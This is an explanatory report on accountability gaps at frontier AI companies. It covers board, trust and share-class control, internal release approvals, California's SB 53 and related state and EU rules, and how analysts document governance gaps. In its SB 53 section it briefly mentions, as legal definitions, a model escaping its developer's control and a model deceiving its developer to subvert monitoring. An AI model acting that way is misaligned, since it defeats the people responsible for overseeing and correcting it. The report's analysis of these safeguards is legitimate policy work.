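# Gaps in the Corporate Accountability of Frontier AI Developers, and How Outside Analysts Document Them

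## What accountability means at a frontier AI company, and what must be made public

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A small number of people at each company decide how to train a model, what staff may use it for internally, and when outsiders get access. Those decisions can affect people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company.

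Corporate accountability means that decision-makers must answer to someone who can question, correct, overrule or remove them. An accountability structure is an arrangement that achieves this. A governance gap is a point where the arrangement is absent, undisclosed, not binding, not independent or never shown to work. Outside analysts look for these gaps mainly in published documents, so what they can find depends largely on what the rules require companies to publish.

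### Who answers to whom

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. They do not vote on products. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Much of the board's work happens in committees of a few directors each, such as an audit committee that oversees the accounts and another that handles executive pay. A committee generally has only the power the board has given it.

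In practice, power can be distributed quite differently. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can choose the board that supervises him. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no outside shareholders of its own. The directors who could overrule its management are Alphabet's, and they also oversee a search engine and an advertising business.

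Directors and officers owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Its two main parts are care, which means informing oneself properly before deciding, and loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf when directors breach these duties, but American courts rarely second-guess decisions made in good faith by informed directors with no conflict of interest. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, note that officers and directors are not normally personally liable for their company's violations unless they took a direct part in wrongdoing or completely neglected their supervisory duties. Because directors owe their fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders, an outsider harmed by a model may have a claim against the company but not against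 its directors for breach of that duty.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both PBCs under Delaware law. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). The company must report on its public purpose to shareholders at least every two years, but it has no general duty to show the report to anyone else. The PBC form therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety, but gives the public no way to make them do it. In addition to this form, Anthropic has a trust that can elect most of its directors, and a nonprofit,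 the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company.

### One release decision, from test results to approval

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for when it has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which reproduces the relevant passages of OpenAI's framework as they stood in December 2025.

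Staff first measure what the model can do in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best supporting tools they have. An independent tester could also take part at this stage, but OpenAI commits to working with one only if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

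The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. If the model has crossed a threshold that OpenAI labels High, the group also looks at whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. This is a second point at which outsiders can take part. The group then makes a recommendation to senior management, which decides. (Anthropic's policy of the same period gave the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", an employee in charge of carrying out the policy.) The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's management and can require safety changes and halt a release.

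The federal government also takes part in this sequence, mostly on a voluntary basis. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The White House considered making some form of review compulsory in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, but the executive order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. The government still has compulsory powers, and on June 12 it used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and another model, Fable.

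Outside testers, outside experts and federal evaluators therefore take part before release because the company lets them. In the usual sequence, only the directors, or a committee or trust with power over them, can overrule management without being invited to. This is why so much outside analysis concerns who holds those positions and who appointed them.

### Five kinds of gap

The most obvious gap is a missing structure, such as a rule for when to stop. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither, so a director who wanted to hold management to it would have had no stopping rule to enforce.

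In other cases the structure exists, but outsiders cannot see it. California law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how closely officials read them.

A promise may also fail to bind the company that makes it. Google DeepMind wrote in its policy that if a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". A company that considered sharing the information and then told nobody would not clearly have broken that promise.

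A check is not independent if the people doing it also did the work, or depend for their salary on those who did, even if they are honest. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, assigned its own engineering team to run the tests that would trigger stricter precautions for their own product, and to alert the board if a model passed the threshold. Outside advisers would "potentially" help.

The hardest gap to document is an accountability structure that nobody has ever seen work. A board committee might have the power to block any release and have approved every one so far. That record would fit both a careful committee that found nothing wrong and one that would never refuse the chief executive. A refusal or a forced change would help to tell them apart, and a realistic drill might too. Anthropic promised in its policy to rehearse a pause in training, and the results would be some evidence,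 though weak, if outsiders could see them.

One arrangement can have several of these problems at once. If a developer picks and pays its own tester, and reserves the right to go without one, the tester's independence is questionable and the developer's promise to test is not binding.

### What companies publish, and why

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks reach set levels. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies began publishing both voluntarily, partly to reassure governments and customers, and they can weaken any commitment they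 adopted voluntarily. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, is also voluntary.

Securities filings exist to protect investors. A company that offers shares to the public must file a prospectus, and regular reports afterwards, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets. These documents cover who holds voting power and how much, how directors are chosen, the company's deals with insiders, and serious risks to the business. Investors can sue over a material misstatement, so lawyers check the wording carefully, and analysts tend to trust it more than a blog post. A company that stays private files almost none of this information.

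Nonprofits must file a yearly return, Form 990, to keep their tax exemption, and anyone may inspect it. It lists board members, senior officers' pay, grants, and related organisations. The form is irrelevant to most AI companies, but it applies to the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. The return can become available most of a year after the period it covers, and its questions are about money and board procedure, not model safety.

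State laws and European rules are the newest source, and the only compulsory one written to address dangerous AI models. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities law because it requires companies to disclose information but leaves the public and others, rather than the state, to judge which models are good or bad.

### California's SB 53, step by step

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed a failed bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened an expert group to work out a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote,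 CSIS found. The final text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to put their policies in writing, follow them and file reports.

The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law focuses on "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or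 serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Most of the harms that people already blame on chatbots fall outside this definition.

A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

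- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow
- the review of those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
- the use of third parties to assess risk
- internal governance practices
- the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy think tank, pointed out that the law prescribes no standards or methods for any of this, but holds a company to whatever it has set for itself. The law works mainly by making voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a lower standard up to a month after it took effect.

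A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Every covered developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card containing all this information meets the requirement. The duty applies only when a developer "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report.

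Large developers must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. This requirement does not set a standard for the quality of the assessments.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and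 shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public will get its first regular information about these incidents from an anonymised annual summary, due from January 2027.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. Separate provisions protect employees who report dangers.

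Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers face them. The penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt in other ways, but the fine alone is unlikely to stop a company that is about to launch a major product. The fine also falls on the company rather than the executive who approved the release.

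John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and public bodies check the companies' claims. They add that California still needs to build its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The text of the law develops the trust side of this bargain much more fully than the verification side. SB 53 itself gives no agency a right to inspect a company's test records. It also sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, says the same of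 California law as a whole. Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up recommendations on matters including compulsory independent verification.

### New York, Illinois and the European code

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | Underlying duties since August 2025 |
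| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies with severity |
| Compulsory yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident reports | European AI Office |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law, but amendments brought the two closer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The important differences are that New York gives companies three days to report an incident, compared with California's fifteen, and that a new state office can write further rules, as *New York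 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. New York can therefore tighten the details without passing another law.

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the law's significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own standards, not whether those standards were good. New York first passed a similar audit clause but dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Penalties in Illinois rise from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort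 to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The framework and audit duties both take effect in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The European Union's code of practice spells out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, including methods that American laws leave to the company. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, test with state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They send a detailed report on the model to the European AI Office, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The regulator therefore sees more than it would in California, but the public may not. According to CSIS, the European rules also cover more models, more types of risk and a wider set of harms,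 including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a case that OpenAI disclosed to both the AI Office and the public. It contrasts the case with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, but warns that the European reporting duty also has important limits.

The American rules may change. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override the states' laws, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge them in court. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) shows that all three states already let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. In California this option applies to incident reporting, and a developer that chooses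 it but doesn't meet the federal standard also violates state law.

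## How analysts build a case from public documents

Many published claims about governance gaps begin when someone reads a company's documents and can't find the answer to a reasonable question. An analyst can easily overlook a document, or treat a missing sentence about a governance structure as proof that the structure doesn't exist. There is no official manual, but careful analysts follow roughly the same steps. One finding about Google DeepMind illustrates all of them, because Google has published enough to test it.

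### Choosing a question

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It wrote of Google DeepMind, "It remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership." This is a narrower issue than whether Google DeepMind is "well governed", which nobody can settle from documents.

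A full answer would name a body with the power to refuse a release and establish that executives can't overrule the refusal. Writing this standard down before reading any documents helps analysts avoid raising it after they find a partial answer. Alphabet's board doesn't count, because it has the power but doesn't normally review individual model releases. Analysts want to know whether anyone inside the release process has that power.

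### Collecting documents and fixing their dates

The analyst then lists the documents where an answer should appear. For Google, these include its safety framework, the reports it publishes with each model, its yearly report on responsible AI, and the charters of Alphabet's board committees. An analyst who finds no answer can then say which documents were searched, so that others can check the finding.

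Dates matter because companies keep revising their documents. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the latest listed in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Companies also edit old pages. A post by Google DeepMind (2025) is dated 22 September 2025 but now includes a passage about version 3.1, which came out the following April. An analyst who relied on the post's date would credit the company with version 3.1 almost seven months too early.

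As a precaution, analysts usually save a dated copy of everything. Third-party archives also help, such as AGORA, which holds the text of version 2.0 without its introduction and notes. Some companies keep their own archives. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of former safety goals and the dates on which the company set, completed and removed them. This is good practice, but the company decides what goes into the archive.

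### Reading the operative words

Next, the analyst quotes the words that create a duty or a power. In statutes and corporate charters, "shall" normally marks a duty and "may" a permission. Company policies tend to use "will" for a duty and phrases such as "aim to" or "intend to" for statements weaker than a promise.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both firm and weak verbs. Google "will assess" how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability once the model crosses an early-warning threshold. It "may engage relevant external actors, including governments", which commits it to nothing. A weak verb can be honest, since a company may not know which experts it will need next year.

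The most important limit on releases in Google's framework applies to models that have reached one of its capability levels. Google will release such a model outside the company "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", so a release without that decision would break the policy. But Google chooses which body is "appropriate" and has latitude in deciding what is "acceptable". For misuse risks, for instance, it may take into account that a rival's public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. The governance section describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" but names no committees or job titles.

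In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve its response when a model crossed an early-warning threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It also wrote that the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.1 omits both the names and that sentence.

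### Coding the answers and looking for contrary evidence

An analyst who has found a gap has a reason to stop reading, so it is worth searching for a document that would prove the finding wrong. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, is a good candidate in this case. It explains that model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". The same passage describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, but that council only offers perspectives and recommendations.

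The analyst can now label each part of the question as answered, partly answered or not addressed, and keep the quotation beside the label so that others can dispute the label.

| Document | Which body decides? | Can it refuse a release? | Can executives overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 (February 2025) | Partial: three councils, as examples, for response plans | Stated: general release waits for an unnamed body's approval | Silent |
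| Progress Report (February 2026) | Stated: Launch Review forum | Partial: it "approves" releases | Silent |
| Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Silent: "appropriate governance function" | Stated, for models at a listed capability level | Silent |

Google DeepMind therefore does have a release gate. FLI's narrower finding still holds, because none of these documents covers what happens if the forum refuses and the chief executive disagrees. Google also did not explain in the Progress Report who sits on the forum. Executives can probably overrule it, but that is a guess based on the fact that internal committees usually get their authority from the executives they report to.

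A staff member at GovAI, a research institute, read version 3.1 in much the same way. The post, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The agreement between the two analysts supports their reading of the text but adds little evidence about the company, since both worked from the same framework.

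FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so an analyst also has to check what has changed since. In August, Google promoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, to senior vice president of the division, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Later that month, news broke that Google was moving the roughly 90 people on its AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to its lobbyists. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal concerns that the team would lose independence. The team tests models for risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, so the move affects who supplies the evidence for a release decision, though it doesn't show who makes that decision.

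On September 30, Google announced that it was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google is evidently willing to hold a model back, but the episode would answer FLI's question only if executives had wanted a full release and lost the argument.

### Asking the company

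The last step before publication is to send the company the finding and supporting quotations, and give it time to reply. Analysts should also ask a question that is hard to answer vaguely. In this case, they could ask, "If the Launch Review forum refuses to approve a model and the chief executive wants to release it, whose decision stands?"

A company's replies can correct mistakes, but outsiders often can't verify them. When staff worried about the responsibility team's move, Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said that its remit and staffing would stay the same and that it would keep its access to Google DeepMind. Google said the move was meant to bring safety and responsibility teams together and give them more influence. Both replies appear in a Russian news report, Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). An analyst should print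 them and note that King is describing her own team.

### What silence can prove

When an analyst finds no mention of a structure, it may not exist, it may be confidential, or the company may have disclosed it somewhere the analyst didn't look. For example, anyone who read only version 3.1 would have missed the Launch Review forum.

When an analyst finds no disclosure of a structure, two probabilities determine how strongly this suggests that the structure doesn't exist. Let *p* be the chance that a company with the structure would disclose it, and *f* the chance that the analyst would find the disclosure. If the structure doesn't exist, the analyst finds nothing, assuming the company doesn't lie. If it does exist, the analyst still finds nothing with probability 1 − *pf*. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the structure is missing by 1/(1 − *pf*).

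Suppose the analyst starts at even odds and searches well (*f* = 0.9). If companies rarely disclose this kind of structure (*p* = 0.1), finding no disclosure raises the probability that the structure is missing from 50% to only 52%. If they usually disclose it (*p* = 0.8), the probability rises to 78%. These numbers are made up, but they show that the strength of the argument depends mostly on *p*, which is how confidently we should have expected the company to publish.

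Analysts have the strongest reason to expect a document when a law requires its publication. If a large developer releases a new frontier model covered by California's SB 53 and has no transparency report on its website that day, the absence is evidence of a violation. But the law doesn't specify how much detail a framework must give about internal governance, so Google's failure to name a body with halting authority isn't clearly a violation.

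A company's silence is also more telling when its rivals disclose the same information. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares several companies' policies and finds that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release and may accept the remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's regular risk reports. The board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the argument depends on how little risk Anthropic adds to what already exists. OpenAI published its arrangement even though it is unflattering, so it is difficult to see why Google would need to keep its own secret for security or commercial reasons. A company with an independent veto would also have good reason to advertise it.

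OpenAI disclosed that its leaders can override its safety advisers, so the Future of Life Institute could recommend that it remove that power. Google disclosed less, and the institute recommended that it clarify who decides. If analysts punish an admission more heavily than an omission, they give companies a reason to publish less.

A disclosure that disappears is suggestive too, but it can have an innocent explanation. The three councils may have lost their role, or Google may have renamed them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also notes that the new version of the framework refers to "Google" where earlier ones referred to "Google DeepMind", so a list made up mostly of Google DeepMind's councils may no longer have fitted. Overall, the omission makes it more likely, but is far from proving, that nobody below Alphabet's board can stop a release against executives' wishes.

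### Getting records that a company has not posted

Some documents are public even though the company hasn't put them online. A Delaware corporation must file its certificate of incorporation with the state, and anyone can order a copy for a fee. In 2024 an outside researcher obtained Anthropic's certificate this way and posted it. Outsiders, who had depended largely on Anthropic's own account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could then read the legal terms of the special shares the trust uses to elect directors.

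This method is limited because Delaware doesn't require companies to file their bylaws, shareholder agreements or lists of shareholders, and Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. The researcher tried to work out how many votes each investor had, which would show who could change the trust's powers, but concluded that public information wasn't enough. Some shares from the same funding round carried votes and others didn't. The researcher then asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

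Legal documents are also easy to misread. The researcher had worried that a provision letting the company and some shareholders enforce the trust agreement was a loophole. Someone independent said it was ordinary in Delaware and would matter only if the trust broke its own rules. The researcher reported this advice as unverified, which is about all a non-lawyer can responsibly do. A certificate can go out of date as soon as the company files an amendment, so the analyst has to record when the copy was made and order a new one later.

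### The analysts' own interests

Analysts who criticise companies for lacking independence have interests of their own. FLI grades companies, but it is also an advocacy group. The items in its Index include whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI still got an F, so there is no sign that the donation led to a more lenient grade.

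People also move between research institutes, companies and government. In an unusually open disclosure, the notes to the November 2026 Carnegie report on California's SB 53, by Ziosi and colleagues, show that five of the thirteen writers and one of the five advisers had changed jobs by the time it came out. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI, and SB 53 applies to both companies. Michael Chen had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports the law requires. Two other writers had moved to Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, and one to another research institute.

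None of this shows that anyone softened their writing. Few people understand both the technology and the law, so companies and governments want to hire them. Still, someone who hopes to work at a company has a reason to go easy on it, just as an advocate has a reason to be harsh. The notes list each person's old and new employers but not when they began discussing the new job, which a reader would need to know to judge the conflict.

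A less obvious problem is that the field is small. The person who wrote the post on Google's framework works at GovAI, as do two of the Carnegie writers, and Robert Trager, one of FLI's reviewers, also has a position there. Reports may agree partly because their writers talk to each other. The best protection is the quotation beside each code, which readers can check against the source. A reader who distrusts FLI can open Google's framework and look for a named body with the power to stop a release.

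## Charter and prospectus evidence on who controls Anthropic

Until October 2026, outsiders could read Anthropic's charter but not the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). On October 22, Theo Francis still called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed its terms (*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, Bilanz, 2026, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article). Four days later, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares on the Nasdaq and attached 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among them.

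*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amended filing in early November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. When the shares began trading on November 19, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the same division of power that Anthropic had set out in October. The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders have just over half the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide, including who fills the other three seats.

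### What each class of share can do

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no vote on general matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
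| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors, and the founders themselves | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F keeps 50.1% of general votes however little of Anthropic the founders own, whereas Mark Zuckerberg would lose his voting control of Meta if he sold enough of his shares. Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that the founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, with roughly 240 million shares each out of some 17 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still let them decide general votes.

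They hold more than 50.1% of the vote, because they also vote their own Class A shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke. Anthropic warned investors, in a passage of the prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A votes would usually not change the result.

There is one exception while Class F lasts. If a majority of the founders still in the LLC can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors could decide the issue. For example, if Class A holders back a proposal by 60 to 40, Class F adds about 30 percentage points for it and 20 against, and the proposal passes by 60 to 40 overall.

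Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1%. If only three were left, two of them would be a majority and could win any general vote.

### Electing the board, and dismissing the chief executive

The trust's directors hold four of the seven board seats, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count in the vote for those four. This matters most if the board and the chief executive disagree, because four directors can dismiss a chief executive against the wishes of the other three. The founders could not reverse the dismissal at a stockholder meeting, since stockholders elect directors, not executives. The trust therefore has a formal way to remove Dario Amodei, but it has to act through directors who owe their legal duties to the company and may disagree with the trustees. If they do disagree, the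 trustees can replace them.

In practice, the trust's directors did not hold a majority of the board for much of 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of October 7. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

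That left three of the trust's directors and three others, and under the certificate then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's directors had voted to delay a model and the others had voted to release it, he would have had the deciding vote. If the trust's directors had voted to dismiss him, his conflict of interest would presumably have ruled out a casting vote, but the motion would have failed on a tie anyway. Anthropic needed a new charter for the listing, so the tie-break may not have survived. Still, the trust's power to appoint four directors gave it much less control during the five months when one of those seats was vacant.

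The listing also gave the founders control of Razavi's seat, which investors used to elect separately. With their 50.1%, the founders can now decide all three seats that the trust doesn't fill. Once Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Outside investors will then be able to win some of those seats, but it will take years before they can contest them all. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

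The trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from requirements such as having an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. An arrangement meant to make executives answer to independent people has therefore allowed an executive to help choose directors, although the trust has the final say on its own four.

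### Selling the company

A sale of Anthropic would normally need the support of both the trust's directors and the founders. Under Delaware law, a merger usually needs the board's approval and then a majority of stockholders' votes. The trust's four directors could refuse to approve a merger, and the founders could use their Class F stock to vote down one the board had approved.

Even a buyer who purchased every Class A share on the market would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors without the founders' support.

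The certificate that loops read also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major events, including the transfer of a majority of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. The notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors or replace them, but does not let them veto the event.

### Overruling the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In summarizing the point, he doesn't specify how many employees must agree, or whether they would be reversing one decision or permanently removing the trust's powers. An override would be a remote possibility if nearly every employee had to agree, but if half were enough, the trust could probably do little that the founders strongly opposed.

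The founders can't change the trust's powers without its consent through the ordinary procedure. In Delaware the board must first propose a change to the charter, and a class of shares normally gets its own vote on a change that would harm its special rights. The trust's directors could refuse to propose the change, and the trust could block it in the class vote because it holds the only Class T share. If a general stockholder vote were enough, the founders wouldn't need employees' help. Mowshowitz's reading makes sense only if the charter or the trust agreement contains a special procedure in which Class E shares count.

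Anthropic has had some special procedure for changing the trust since announcing it in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the original design. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company could change the trust with the agreement of the trustees and the stockholders or, until the trust had its majority, of the trustees and the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. The supermajority required would grow over time, as Anthropic gained experience with the structure and its technology became more powerful.

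*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this failsafe, arguing that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic's announcement did not give the size of the supermajority. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a database entry that an AI model checked against its source, the figure was 75% of voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. Both versions had an alternative route that counted the founders' stock separately, and the earlier one also relied on investors' preferred stock.

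These figures are leads rather than firm evidence. They are also hard to reconcile with loops's reading of the September 2026 certificate, in which loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic may have moved the clause, or the two accounts may be based on different versions of the certificate.

If a rule like the 85% one survived the listing, Class F would change who could use it. All the Class A votes come to 49.9%, so outside investors could no longer overrule the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. The override Mowshowitz describes would be easier for them if it needs only employees' support. It may have replaced the older route, with employees taking the place of the preferred investors, but that is a guess.

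| | 2023 design | Shortly before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's board seats | 1 of 5, rising to 2 and then 3 | 4 of 7, one of them vacant | 4 of 7 |
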